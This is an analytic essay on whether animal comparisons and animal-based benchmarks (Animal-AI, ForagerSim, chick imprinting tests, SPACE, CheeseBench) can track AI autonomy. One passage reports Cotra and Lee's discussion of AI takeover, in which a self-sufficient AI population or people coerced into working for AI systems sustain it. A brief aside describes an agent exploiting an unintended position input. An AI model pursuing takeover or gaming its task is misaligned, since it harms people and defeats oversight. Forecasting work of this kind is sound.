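Moravec had a better measure in the same article, which was how long a robot could run before it needed help. Customers sent robots back if they worked perfectly for a month and then wedged themselves in a corner or fell down the stairs, so he concluded that a commercial robot had to run for six months without help. The best robots that planned their own routes could run for only days in office corridors. This standard doesn't require a comparison with animals, anyone can check it, and it is closer to what people worried about autonomy want to know.

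### Biological anchors and the honey bee

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, revived the comparison with brains in a 2020 draft report on biological anchors. She estimated when developers could train a transformative model, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Moravec had estimated only the computing needed to run a brain-like machine. Cotra started from a similar figure, but also estimated the computing needed to train the model and when someone could afford it. Her median date was 2050.

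The method assumes that a machine needs roughly as much computing as a brain to do the same job. As evidence, Cotra pointed out that computer vision models were about as good as bees at visual tasks and used about as much computing. An intern at Open Philanthropy then checked this using published results.

The bee results came from a 2004 experiment with a three-chambered maze. Each bee saw a sample picture at the entrance and then chose among four pictures at the far end, with sugar water behind the correct one. The correct picture was identical to the sample in training, but in the hardest test it only belonged to the same category, such as landscapes or star-shaped flowers. The bees chose correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, even though nobody had trained them to sort pictures by category.

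For the machine, the intern chose an image classifier from 2019 that had to sort small pictures into five categories after seeing one example of each. It was right 72.8 percent of the time. The intern estimated that the bees would have scored about 55 percent with five choices, so the classifier did somewhat better. It also seemed to need far less computing for each picture:

- bee: 13 billion operations per second × 1/3 of the brain × 5 seconds ≈ 20 billion operations
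- classifier: about 20 million operations

That makes the classifier about a thousand times more efficient, but the bee's figure is very uncertain. The experiment did not record how long a bee took to decide, so the five seconds are a guess. If a bee needs only half a second, the classifier is only about a hundred times more efficient. The estimate of the bee's computing power is just as uncertain. Moravec's rule would give a one-milligram bee brain about 50 MIPS, roughly 1/260 of the intern's figure for the whole brain.

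The comparison was also unfair to the bee, as the intern acknowledged. Engineers had built the classifier for this kind of task, whereas a bee also uses its brain to fly, forage and find its way home. Bees may also have done badly because they could see only about 20 by 20 pixels of detail in the pictures from where they chose. One reviewer guessed that a fairer comparison would cut the machine's advantage from a thousandfold to about twentyfold.

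Entering the thousandfold figure directly into Cotra's model moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2035, but the intern advised moving it only to 2045. A guess about how long a bee looks at a picture can therefore shift the forecast by several years.

Still, this comparison was an improvement on "insect-level intelligence" because it specified the species, the task and the scores, which let others find its weak points. By 2019 a machine had roughly matched bees at sorting pictures, but the classifier could not choose actions, so the result is almost no evidence about autonomy.

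### Brooks's mouse and dog, and LeCun's cat

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than", so they fail only if the event happens before the predicted date. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) gives the list's status as of July 2026.

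| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's verdict in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that gets around almost any US home, as a lab demonstration | 2026 | none so far |
| The same robot as an expensive product | 2030 | open, but the date looks too optimistic |
| Robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door, in use | 2028 | correct, called early |
| Robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | 2028 | correct, called early |
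| AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | 2030 | open |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | open |

Brooks has been right that robots would improve more slowly than many people expected in 2018. But slow progress can't prove a "no earlier than" prediction wrong. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2048" beside every item in the table would have a perfect score so far. Brooks's record therefore shows that he was cautious about robots, not that mice and dogs are useful milestones.

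The delivery prediction is easy to check because it describes a job, but the animal predictions are much harder to settle. Brooks uses "ongoing existence" to mean that no day is a repeat of another, and he thought every AI system in 2018 lacked this. He added that explaining the mouse would take "a whole new blog post". His January 2026 scorecard comes closer to a test by describing an agent that knows what should be the same as yesterday and what has probably changed. A tester could move the food or block a path overnight and see whether the agent adjusts. The dog prediction depends on how a robot *seems*, and a well-behaved robot pet could convince some owners long before it could do what a dog does.

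Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, repeatedly tried to reassure people in 2024 by saying that the best AI systems were not as smart as a house cat. He argued that researchers should have at least a hint of how to design a machine smarter than a cat before anyone urgently tried to control machines much smarter than people.

LeCun's remark assumes that machines must surpass cats before they become dangerous, which is the necessity reading. A cat can still do many things that no robot can, but a language model has since helped produce the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In the remark, LeCun doesn't name a task that would settle which is ahead overall, or give any reason to think that the things cats do better are the ones that would make an AI system dangerous.

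### Self-sufficient AI

At the start of 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone that still involves survival but no longer compares AI with animals. The milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, defined as a set of AI systems, with all their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to mine raw materials, manufacture new chips and constantly repair its machines, much as a body repairs itself. Simulated survival tests cover only a small part of this.

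She chose this milestone because an AI population that killed everyone before it could support itself would soon shut down too. She thinks self-sufficiency is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. That would put it around 2036, well before the median of 2050 for transformative AI in her 2020 report.

In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra calls full AI self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone". AI systems might take control while people still did essential physical work for them, willingly or under threat. Self-sufficiency is required for one extreme outcome, so it would give poor warning of less extreme ones.

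Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. His scepticism comes partly from a forecast he made six years before the interview, when he wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear on pavements everywhere. The company he wrote about has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere, though he thinks the hardware already worked.

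Cotra and Lee also disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra suspects it is mostly their control software, so a better model could make existing robots useful quickly. Lee puts more weight on clumsy hands, short battery life and the cost of repairs. Simulated animal tasks test the software, so scores on them could be quite informative if Cotra is right. But if Lee is right, a model could do very well in simulation years before any robot could do the same work in a mine or factory.

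For earlier warning, Cotra suggests tracking how many people it takes to keep AI systems running, which she guesses is now tens of millions. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group acting willingly or under threat could be enough to sustain an AI takeover. Lee doubts it will fall that far soon, because mines, cables and power lines are spread all over the world and each needs someone nearby to do the last one percent of the work.

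## Trained agents in simulated animal experiments

Moravec and Brooks had no standard test when they compared machines with insects and mice. One candidate since 2019 is Animal-AI, a simulated laboratory in which software agents attempt copies of experiments that psychologists run on rats, crows, apes and chicks. Most of these agents learned by reinforcement learning and can do nothing outside their simulated worlds, so they are nowhere near dangerous autonomy. Their results are more useful for checking whether a high score requires the ability being tested, and for finding out what makes scores rise.

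### From the animal laboratory to the arena

A psychologist who puts a rat in a maze assumes that the rat can walk, can see and wants food. The maze must be impossible to solve without the skill under study, such as spatial memory, so the psychologist has to remove other clues, such as the smell of the food. The original 2019 paper on *The Animal-AI Environment* adopts these rules with one change. Developers can train their agents beforehand in a "playground" with all the objects, because an untrained agent hasn't learned that it can push a box or climb a ramp.

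The agent is a ball one unit wide in a square arena 40 units across. It moves forwards or backwards, turns, sees through one camera and senses its own speed. Moving is therefore very easy, although *Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024) presents a later version whose agent has limbs. Green food earns points and ends the episode, while yellow food earns points and lets it continue. Touching a red ball or red floor ends the episode in failure, and the agent loses points quickly on orange floor. It also loses 1/T of a point at each step to imitate hunger, where T is the number of steps allowed, so an agent that never moves finishes on −1. Each task has a pass mark.

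The full test, called the Testbed, has 900 tasks (300 in three variants each) divided into ten levels. The first four levels cover finding food in the open, choosing between foods, getting round obstacles and avoiding danger. At level 5, the agent must work out where food is hidden. Level 6 repeats earlier tasks with strange colours, and level 7 repeats them with the lights going out. The last three levels cover tracking objects that pass out of sight, comparing quantities, and using objects as tools.

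One level 8 task tests object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. The agent sees a green ball in the middle of a patch of red floor. The arena goes dark, and the ball rolls behind a wall on the left. When the lights come back on, the agent has to go round the red floor and look behind the wall.

An agent that heads for the place where it last saw the ball would die on the red floor, so the task rules out that shortcut. But an agent could still pass without keeping track of the ball, by following the rule "if there is no food in sight, look behind the nearest wall". Testers can detect this strategy by adding walls that are out of the ball's path or too small to hide it, as experimenters have done with chicks.

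The organisers kept all 900 tasks secret during the first competition. Entrants got the arena, the objects, short descriptions of the categories and limited feedback on their scores. Psychologists often count only an animal's first encounter with an apparatus, because later successes may just show that it has learned a routine. The same problem could have arisen if developers had known the tasks and trained agents on them.

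### The 2019 Olympics

The Animal-AI Olympics drew over 60 entries, according to GoodAI's *Animal olympics results*, a summary from one of the competition's supporters. Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020), in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, group the results by twelve types of task, which cut across the ten levels. They also wrote a simple agent that did not learn, but compared the colours on the left and right of its view and then steered towards food and away from danger. The last two columns of the table cover only the entrants that beat this agent overall.

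| Type of task | Simple agent (% passed) | Average entrant (%) | Best entrant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| Y-shaped mazes | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Detours | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Radial mazes | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Working out where food must be | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Waiting for better food | 32.1 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Object permanence | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
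| Comparing quantities | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Tool use | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| Changed colours and surprises | 26.7 | 35.0 | 54.4 |
| Lights going out | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |

The simple agent, which had no memory and no plan, passed about 28 percent of the 900 tasks. A forecaster who saw that total might wrongly credit it with a fair amount of animal-like ability. It also beat the average entrant on support and gravity, because many trained agents ignored food in the top half of their view. Their developers had mostly trained them with food on the ground.

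The winning agent, Trrrrr, used PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and a network with some memory. Its developer, Denys Makoviichuk, built training arenas by hand, watched what the agent did wrong, and changed the arenas or the rewards to correct it. For example, a small reward for moving upwards taught it to look for ramps. Crosby and colleagues also checked how evenly each entrant's successes were spread across the task types. Only the top two, Trrrrr and an agent called ironbar, qualified as generalists.

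### Newer methods on the same tasks

The 2025 version of *The Animal-AI Environment* adds results for standard PPO and for DreamerV3, a newer method that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. The researchers trained each for 25 million steps on increasingly hard tasks. By then the Testbed was public, and the training included one variant of every task.

Even so, DreamerV3 would have come only 25th out of 64 in the Olympics. An agent with hand-written rules would have come 27th, a randomly moving agent 60th, and PPO 61st.

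Trrrrr and ironbar took the top two places with PPO, the same basic method used by the agent that would have come 61st, behind random movement. Both winners had customised networks and sharper images. Trrrrr trained for 70 million steps, but ironbar trained for only 20 million, fewer than the lower-ranked PPO agent, so the amount of training cannot fully explain the difference.

A smaller experiment in *The Animal-AI Environment* isolates the effect of how agents are taught. The agent had to press a button to release food, as a rat presses a lever. Some agents practised the full task for two million steps. Others trained for the same number of steps but started in front of the button and gradually further away. DreamerV3 did significantly better with the gradual training. PPO never learned to press the button without it, and with it solved some trials but did not do significantly better than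 chance.

Better lessons could therefore raise scores on the Testbed sharply, with no change in network size or computing power. None of these experiments compared networks of different sizes. A leading indicator also needs comparable scores over several years, but there are only two sets of results here, and they used different training rules. DreamerV3's rank doesn't show that the field made no progress after 2019, because the researchers expected more training and better lessons to raise its score.

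### Children in the same arena

None of these results includes an animal in the arena. The nearest substitute is *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022), in which children aged 6 to 10 played 40 of the tasks online, four from each level. The analysis excluded seven of the 59 children who finished because they had failed too many of the easiest tasks. It also excluded AI agents from the Olympics under the same rule or because of missing data, which left 30. The children had twice as much time per task as the agents, to allow for slower reactions.

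On average, the children earned 61 percent of the available points and the AI agents earned 34 percent. The two groups did not differ significantly on the first two levels, but the children did better on all the others. At least six children solved each task, so none was impossible.

The AI agents also showed signs of using shortcuts. Their scores on a simple food-finding task changed sharply when the walls, floor and ceiling had different colours. Trrrrr could get round a Y-shaped fence when the food was inside the Y, but not when the agent started there. When food was behind a transparent barrier, both top agents drove into the barrier and kept pushing.

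The children's results raise doubts about the arena as well. Both the children and the AI agents did badly when they had to use a hook to bring food within reach, yet human infants can solve a physical version of the task at about 42 weeks, and gorilla infants at about 26 weeks. In the arena, the hook is too big to see all at once, and players cannot grip and pull it. The children's scores were also more closely related to their experience with joystick games than to their age. An agent's failure in the arena is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks an ability than failure with real objects would be, and the same would apply to a chimpanzee tested with a joystick.

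On these 40 tasks ironbar earned 48.96 percent of the points and Trrrrr 48.81 percent. Both totals put them in the 22nd percentile of the children, but their results by level were very different:

| Level | ironbar's percentile among the children | Trrrrr's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding food | 97 | 46 |
| 2. Choosing between foods | 38 | 72 |
| 3. Obstacles | 12 | 4 |
| 4. Avoiding danger | 79 | 75 |
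| 5. Hidden or supported food | 33 | 48 |
| 6. Changed colours and shapes | 1 | 18 |
| 7. Lights going out | 62 | 74 |
| 8. Object permanence | 25 | 0 |
| 9. Comparing quantities | 11 | 11 |
| 10. Using objects as tools | 32 | 21 |

### Working out separate abilities

Results by level are better than a single total but still mix several abilities. An agent can fail an object-permanence task because it forgets the ball, cannot see it clearly or cannot steer round the wall. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) try to separate these causes. They describe each task by its demands, such as the food's distance and size, and then infer which set of abilities would best explain an agent's successes and failures.

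For simple food-finding tasks, the core of their model is roughly:

chance of success = S(navigation ability − distance) × S(eyesight − smallness of food)

S converts the difference between an ability and a demand into a number between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the two parts because good steering cannot make up for not seeing the food. The full version also accounts for food behind the agent, a preference for turning left or right, and random errors.

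Suppose that on a set of tasks with distant, small food, agent A scores 0.9 for navigation and 0.5 for eyesight, and agent B has the reverse. Both succeed 45 percent of the time. If the food is made large enough for either agent to see easily, A's success rate rises to about 90 percent but B's only to about 50 percent. No one could have predicted this difference from the agents' overall success rates on the first set.

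Burden and colleagues applied the method to 68 Olympics agents on 69 tasks, holding back a fifth of the tasks to check its predictions. For agents that passed between 20 and 70 percent of the tasks, the method predicted the held-back results better than the agent's overall pass rate did. One agent with a 54 percent pass rate failed more often as food got smaller and further away. The failures of another, with a 36 percent pass rate, were much less regular. An agent's next result is easier to predict when its failures follow the demands of the task.

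Nobody knows the true abilities of the Olympics agents, so the researchers also invented 30 agents for a harder test of object permanence. One team chose the agents' abilities and simulated their results, and a second team tried to infer the abilities from the results alone. The second team described about 75 percent of the agents correctly, and was especially good at identifying an agent that had object permanence but failed because of some other weakness.

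However, the method could not identify the "fraudsters", agents that imitated object permanence with tricks such as going to where the food was last visible. It also gave wrong results for an agent that had object permanence only in tasks with cups, because the model did not include the type of task. These weaknesses are serious for a benchmark that developers might train on, since training can easily produce tricks and narrow skills. The method can separate the abilities that testers thought to include, but testers must still design tasks on which the tricks fail.

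### ForagerSim

The Animal-AI arena is small compared with the area a foraging animal covers. *ForagerSim*, from October 2026, can simulate worlds several kilometres across, although the largest enclosed world in its experiments is about 300 metres long. To concentrate on navigation, its researchers replaced the camera with 19 rays that return the distance and type of whatever they hit. They tested agents in eight worlds. In five, the agent searches for objects and picks them up. The other three use a well-alternation task adapted from an experiment with rats:

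1. The agent starts beside its home well. A signal gives the direction of another well, chosen at random.
2. The agent goes there and waits within three metres for ten steps. Three reward objects appear, and it collects them.
3. The signal goes off, and the next reward is at the home well. The agent has to find its own way back.
4. After it collects the reward at home, a new random well becomes active and the cycle repeats until time runs out.

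The trip home makes this task harder than searching alone. All wells look alike, so the agent needs either a map or path integration, which means tracking the way home by adding up its own movements.

The researchers compared two kinds of learned agent, PPO and DreamerV3. They set up PPO without memory, so it reacted only to what its rays were hitting, while DreamerV3 had a learned memory. In the search worlds, they also ran an engineered robot system that maps its surroundings as it moves and always heads for the nearest edge of unexplored space. One person played all eight worlds using a display of the same kind of sensor data. The table gives the average number of objects collected.

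| World | PPO | DreamerV3 | Robot system | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: maze of nine connected rooms (6 objects) | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Search: ten houses on fenced plots (60) | 3.7 | 37.9 | 30.2 | 58.8 |
| Search: four mazes joined at a central room (36) | 9.3 | 14.9 | 35.4 | 36.0 |
| Search: five houses blocked by rubble (20) | 5.1 | 16.9 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| Search: the same with smoke and moving figures (20) | 0.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 16.6 |
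| Wells: small box with walls, as in the rat experiment | 9.3 | 57.7 | not tested | 76.2 |
| Wells: endless forest | 4.8 | 29.9 | not tested | 81.8 |
| Wells: four mazes joined at a central room | 1.0 | 4.5 | not tested | 21.6 |

DreamerV3 did well in simple layouts. It collected about three quarters as many objects as the human in the rat-style box, and nearly as many as the human in the houses blocked by rubble. In the four joined mazes it found fewer than half the objects, while the robot system found almost all of them. Both had information about their position there, so the robot system's map probably explains the difference. When the task changed to wells in the same layout, DreamerV3 collected about a fifth as many objects as the human.

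The robot system maps everything as fixed and never pushed through the rubble, so it found nothing in the houses. It also searched the ten fenced plots evenly and ran out of time, whereas the human noticed that objects were always inside the houses.

DreamerV3 also used a shortcut that the researchers had not intended. In an early version of the well task, its inputs included its position relative to the start, where the home well stood. It learned to return to position (0, 0) whenever the signal went off, dodging obstacles on the way. The researchers removed the position reading for the results in the table.

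### Why an agent without memory can solve a maze

The PPO agent found 5.5 of the 6 objects in the nine-room maze even though it could not remember where it had been. The layout comes from Memory Maze, a benchmark meant to test memory. Its corridors connect the rooms well, so an agent that keeps moving and turns away from walls will eventually pass through most of them, and the agent had enough time to revisit places. Cheap robot vacuum cleaners cover a floor in much the same way. The original Memory Maze requires agents to reach the objects in a set order, but *ForagerSim* did not, so PPO's result does not show that the original can be solved without memory.

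Joining separate mazes at a central room makes forgetting more costly. An agent that remembers which of the four mazes it has searched needs four trips from the centre. One that picks a maze at random each time needs, on average:

4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 8.3 trips

This assumes each trip covers a whole maze. But the learned agents also wandered in circles inside the mazes, so they lost even more time.

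The researchers then tried teaching DreamerV3 the four-maze well task gradually. The mazes grew when the agent collected at least eight objects in an episode and shrank when it did not. Three variants also trained its memory over longer stretches of experience. All of them got stuck between 40 and 60 percent of full difficulty. Gradual training had helped DreamerV3 with the button, but here it was not enough, even with the longer memory training. The researchers used only one fairly small version of DreamerV3, with 12 million adjustable weights, so a larger one might still do better.

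*ForagerSim* reports no rat scores to compare with its agents' scores. Its rat-style box also differs from the original apparatus because the inner walls are opaque, the wells stand above the floor, and the agents have a compass. DreamerV3's score of three quarters is relative to one practised human on five maps, so it cannot support a claim that DreamerV3 forages at rat level.

### Newborn chicks and their simulated twins

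The Newborn Embodied Turing Test measures animals and machines on the same task. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used data from chicks that hatched in darkness and lived alone in chambers with two display screens. In the first week, each chick saw one object rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks normally imprint on, or become attached to, the first prominent object they see. In the second week, experimenters measured whether the chick stayed near that object and still recognised it from new angles.

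The researchers built copies of the chambers in a video game engine and raised 312 simulated agents in them. Each agent learned from one of three forms of artificial curiosity, which reward an agent for seeing something new or hard to predict. The agents got no reward for approaching the object. After a million training steps, the researchers turned off all learning for the test.

| Measure | Chicks | Simulated agents |
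|---|---|---|
| Time near the familiar object instead of a blank screen (50% is chance) | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

Another 21 percent of the agents preferred an unfamiliar object whose pixels more closely matched what they had seen in training. The chicks' development also varied much less than the agents', even though all the agents had the same network design. The best form of curiosity raised the share of time spent near the familiar object to 67 percent, while the worst left it at chance.

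Pak and colleagues did not test larger networks or longer training. They note that similar vision networks can learn to recognise objects from new angles in these chambers, so vision may not be the agents' main problem. Earlier agents in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021) did imprint, though by a much easier standard than matching a chick. They preferred their own object to ones with a new colour or shape more often than chance.

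The chick comparison is the fairest of the three benchmarks because the chicks and the agents had the same surroundings, experience and test. But it measures a skill that has little to do with operating for months without help. The well-alternation task is closer to that, but it lacks animal scores.

*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports an experiment on chicks raised in virtual worlds where nothing ever passed behind anything else. When their object disappeared behind a screen, every chick spent more time near the correct screen during the first minute, and all but one did so when the final movement was also hidden. These results are not directly comparable with those from the Olympics, where the average entrant in the table passed only 8 percent of the object-permanence tasks. A chick succeeds by staying near the right screen more than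 chance would predict over many trials, while an arena agent has to reach the food before time runs out. Some agents that failed in the arena might pass by the chicks' standard, but testers would have to score both in the same way to find out.

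## Language models given tests designed for animals

Unlike the agents in the Animal-AI Olympics, language models learned from text and images and have never practised in the arena. They write software and carry out long tasks on computers, so their autonomy matters most to forecasters. Between 2024 and 2026, their scores on animal tests rose from close to zero to above an estimated average for rats and mice. But the tests also changed, and differences in how they presented the surroundings to the model may explain much of the rise.

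### Three models in the Animal-AI arena

*A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) connected GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to the Animal-AI arena and ran each model three times on each of the same 40 tasks the children were given. The models steered by writing short scripts such as "Turn(90); Go(10);", which meant a right turn followed by a move of about ten body widths. A third command let them write down their reasoning. The prompt described the objects, warned about red floor and transparent walls, and gave tips on how far to move.

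The models passed some of the food-finding and food-choosing tasks in the first two levels. They also succeeded occasionally at levels 5, 6 and 8, but failed most of the later tasks. Children did better at every level. The models roughly matched the ten best Olympics agents at levels 3, 8, 9 and 10, but both scored so low there that the comparison means little. Adding a worked example with pictures made no notable difference on the first three levels.

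These models had handicaps that the children did not. They received one image after each script and saw nothing while it ran, so a model that turned around to look behind it could miss food at its side. Models often aimed slightly off, missed the food and had to come back. To save money, the researchers allowed at most 30 scripts per attempt, whereas children and trained agents could change direction at any moment until time ran out. Each model also started every task afresh, while the children could improve over the 40 tasks. The low scores therefore reflect both poor understanding of objects and poor steering, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

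### SPACE and the effect of the view

Apple's SPACE benchmark makes it easier to separate the two because it presents the same task in several forms. In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024) first show a model a walk through one of ten environments. The model then answers multiple-choice questions about the place or finds its own way through it. The environment is presented as first-person images, map images of the few metres around the model, or the same map drawn with text characters.

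The shortcut task goes back to experiments on rats in the 1940s. The walk takes a detour to the goal, and the model has to find a shorter route that it has never seen. Psychologists treat success as a sign of a cognitive map, an internal representation of a place that supports new routes and detours. Each attempt at a route earns:

score = success (0 or 1) × length of shortest route ÷ length of route taken

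A model that arrives by a route twice as long as necessary earns half a point. The table gives the best score by any model for each view, in percent. Moving at random scores zero on the last two tasks, and guessing scores 25 on the others.

| Task | First-person images | Map images | Map in text | People, first-person images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point towards a landmark | 32.0 | 32.5 | 30.7 | 82.8 |
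| Judge distances to landmarks | 36.5 | 40.0 | 40.2 | 83.2 |
| Pick the correct map | 33.3 | 45.0 | 51.7 | 96.6 |
| Retrace a route | 7.4 | 23.6 | 27.5 | not tested |
| Find a shortcut | 6.4 | 25.9 | 26.6 | not tested |

With first-person images, which come closest to what an animal sees, the models were near chance on every task. With a map, the best shortcut score roughly quadrupled, but pointing hardly improved. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of animals, though they tested people and no animals, so the comparison relies on earlier experiments on rats and other species. Their conclusion is hard to dispute for shortcuts, where the score was 6.4 percent. In text, however, the best models matched people at picking target symbols out of a grid.

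Nobody seems to have published SPACE scores for the models of 2026, but progress on similar tests has been very uneven. Mazes drawn in text are close to solved. In SPACE, GPT-4o finished only 21.5 percent of them even though it could see the whole maze. In *Before We Trust Them* (2026), GPT-4o drew a valid route across an easy text map in 80 percent of attempts but failed every time on two harder maps. GPT-5 succeeded every time on all three.

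*4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) showed models an image of a computer-generated landscape and asked them to pick out the same landscape from four pictures. The task resembles one that clinics use to check the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people and rats need for remembering places. Models could recognise a place from the original viewpoint but mostly failed once the camera moved. On the rotated views, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 39 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 31 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Their scores rose to 85 and 55 percent when the positions of objects in the wrong answers differed by more than 30 metres, so the models had some sense of the layout, though a very coarse one.

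Models also do worse with images than with text when the room is the same. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models explore simulated rooms and report where everything was, using either written descriptions or camera images. According to the Stanford AI Lab, GPT-5.2 identified which way objects were facing 97.9 percent of the time from text and 14.3 percent from images. The same model scored 57.1 percent on questions about the rooms when a program had done the exploring, but 46.0 percent when it had to choose where to look. Simple rule-based programs covered the rooms in about 9 steps, while the models needed at least 14 and learned no more.

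Zhang and colleagues also moved or turned some objects after the first exploration. This is close to the test that Brooks's idea of a mouse-like "ongoing existence" suggests. Models often kept reporting the old arrangement after directly observing the new one, especially when they worked from images.

Memory seems to be a separate weakness. *Seeking in Space* (2026) tested what models could still report about objects after the images of them had dropped out of the model's context, the input available to it. GPT-6.1 Terra could give a position for only 14.6 percent of these objects. The smaller Claude Haiku could do so for 47.2 percent, with a typical error of 2.1 metres. Both still had a written record of every move they had made, which they could have used for path integration but mostly did not.

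### Nine rodent experiments as text

CheeseBench, the opening section's example of "animal-level", uses no images in its main results. Bugaud turned nine standard rodent experiments into small grids of text characters. The last column gives his estimate of the success rate for trained rats or mice.

| Experiment | What the animal has to do | Rodent reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | swim to a hidden platform, using landmarks | 85 |
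| Barnes maze | find the one real escape hole among decoys | 80 |
| Star maze | reach the goal arm of a star-shaped maze | 80 |
| T-maze | choose the correct arm | 80 |
| Radial arm maze | empty four baited arms out of eight without going back | 70 |
| Delayed non-match | after a pause, choose the option that was not shown before | 80 |
| Operant chamber | press the correct lever for food | 90 |
| Shuttle box | change compartments at a signal, before a shock | 70 |
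| Place preference | spend more time where rewards came | 75 |

A model can step forward, turn left, turn right or stay put. It normally chooses up to eight moves at a time, sees its last five exchanges with the grid, and can keep 500 characters of notes. The model is told in its prompt that it is in a behavioural experiment and should collect as much reward as possible. The prompt also includes general advice, such as keeping track of position and testing hypotheses, but does not explain any of the nine tasks.

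| Agent | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1 |
| *Rodent reference* | *78.9* |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 51.5 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, 14 billion | 47.5 |
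| InternVL2.5, 8 billion | 38.6 |
| *Random moves* | *38.0* |
| *Simple learning program* | *31.2* |

Random moves succeed 38 percent of the time, so an average in the fifties is less impressive than it looks. The six models with a stated size are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

The usual measure of a network's size is its number of parameters, or adjustable weights. Within the Qwen family, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters added 16.5 points. The two larger Qwen models scored lower than the 7-billion one, though within the margin of error. The 8-billion InternVL model did about as well as random moves, so size is not the main factor. Someone who extrapolated from these six models would have forecast a plateau well below the rodents' scores.

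The proprietary models scored above that plateau, and Bugaud credits the later stages of their training, which probably included reinforcement learning with software tools. This is plausible, but he did not test it, and the developers do not publish the models' sizes. The later OpenAI and Anthropic models mostly did better than the earlier ones. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it mostly stayed where it was.

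### Two tasks that moved in opposite directions

Scores changed most on the radial arm maze, where a rat has to remember which arms it has already emptied over twenty or more moves. No open-weight model succeeded in more than 10 percent of trials. Claude Opus 4.6 then succeeded in 90 percent and Opus 4.7 in 100 percent, with the same grid and the same 500 characters of notes. The transformer design therefore does not explain the open-weight models' failures, though it would have been reasonable to blame it three years ago.

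That perfect score comes from ten trials, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 72 to 100 percent. Opus 4.7 is almost certainly far better than the open-weight models, but its lead over the rodents' 70 percent is much less certain.

The shuttle box test showed the opposite pattern. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model avoided the shock in 95 percent of trials, while most proprietary models did so in only 10 to 40 percent, and the best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 60 percent. Bugaud suggests that stronger models are more cautious about acting before they understand the rewards, and that the 50-step trials end before they commit. Longer trials would be an easy way to test this explanation.

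The simple learning program at the bottom of the table scored 100 percent in the shuttle box, 98 percent in the operant chamber and zero in every maze. It works by recording which moves worked in each situation. By the definition of "animal-level" used here, this program beats rats at avoiding shocks, which is a good reason not to give any single task much weight. But an average can hide a low score on one task. Opus 4.7 averaged 86.7 percent despite scoring no more than 40 percent in the shuttle box, so it must have averaged at least 92 percent on the other eight tasks.

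### Is 86.7 percent rodent-level?

No rat or mouse has run these grids, so Bugaud had to decide what would count as a success in each published rodent experiment, and some of his choices are debatable. The 70 percent for the shuttle box comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, while rats without exercise reached about 53 percent. Using the lower figure reduces the rodent average only from 78.9 to 77.0, so the average is fairly robust to a single mistake. Bugaud's paper and the download page for his software also disagree on the source of the 70 percent. The paper takes it from session 5 of the treadmill experiment, whereas the download page attributes it to session 10 and cites a different article.

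His scoring helps the models more. Each model played every task in three text views: a map from above, a cropped map centred on the agent, and an imitation of a first-person view built from characters. The headline average uses the best result from the three views for each task. Counting only the map from above lowers the averages by about 5 to 15 points, which would put Opus 4.7 between 72 and 82 percent, a range that includes the rodent reference.

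Luck accounts for part of this. If a model has a true success rate of 80 percent in every view and gets ten independent trials in each, the best of its three results will average about 90 percent. With 50 trials per view, the typical number for the open-weight models, luck adds only about five points. The scoring rule therefore also exaggerates the lead of the proprietary models, though luck cannot explain a jump from 10 to 100 percent in the radial arm maze.

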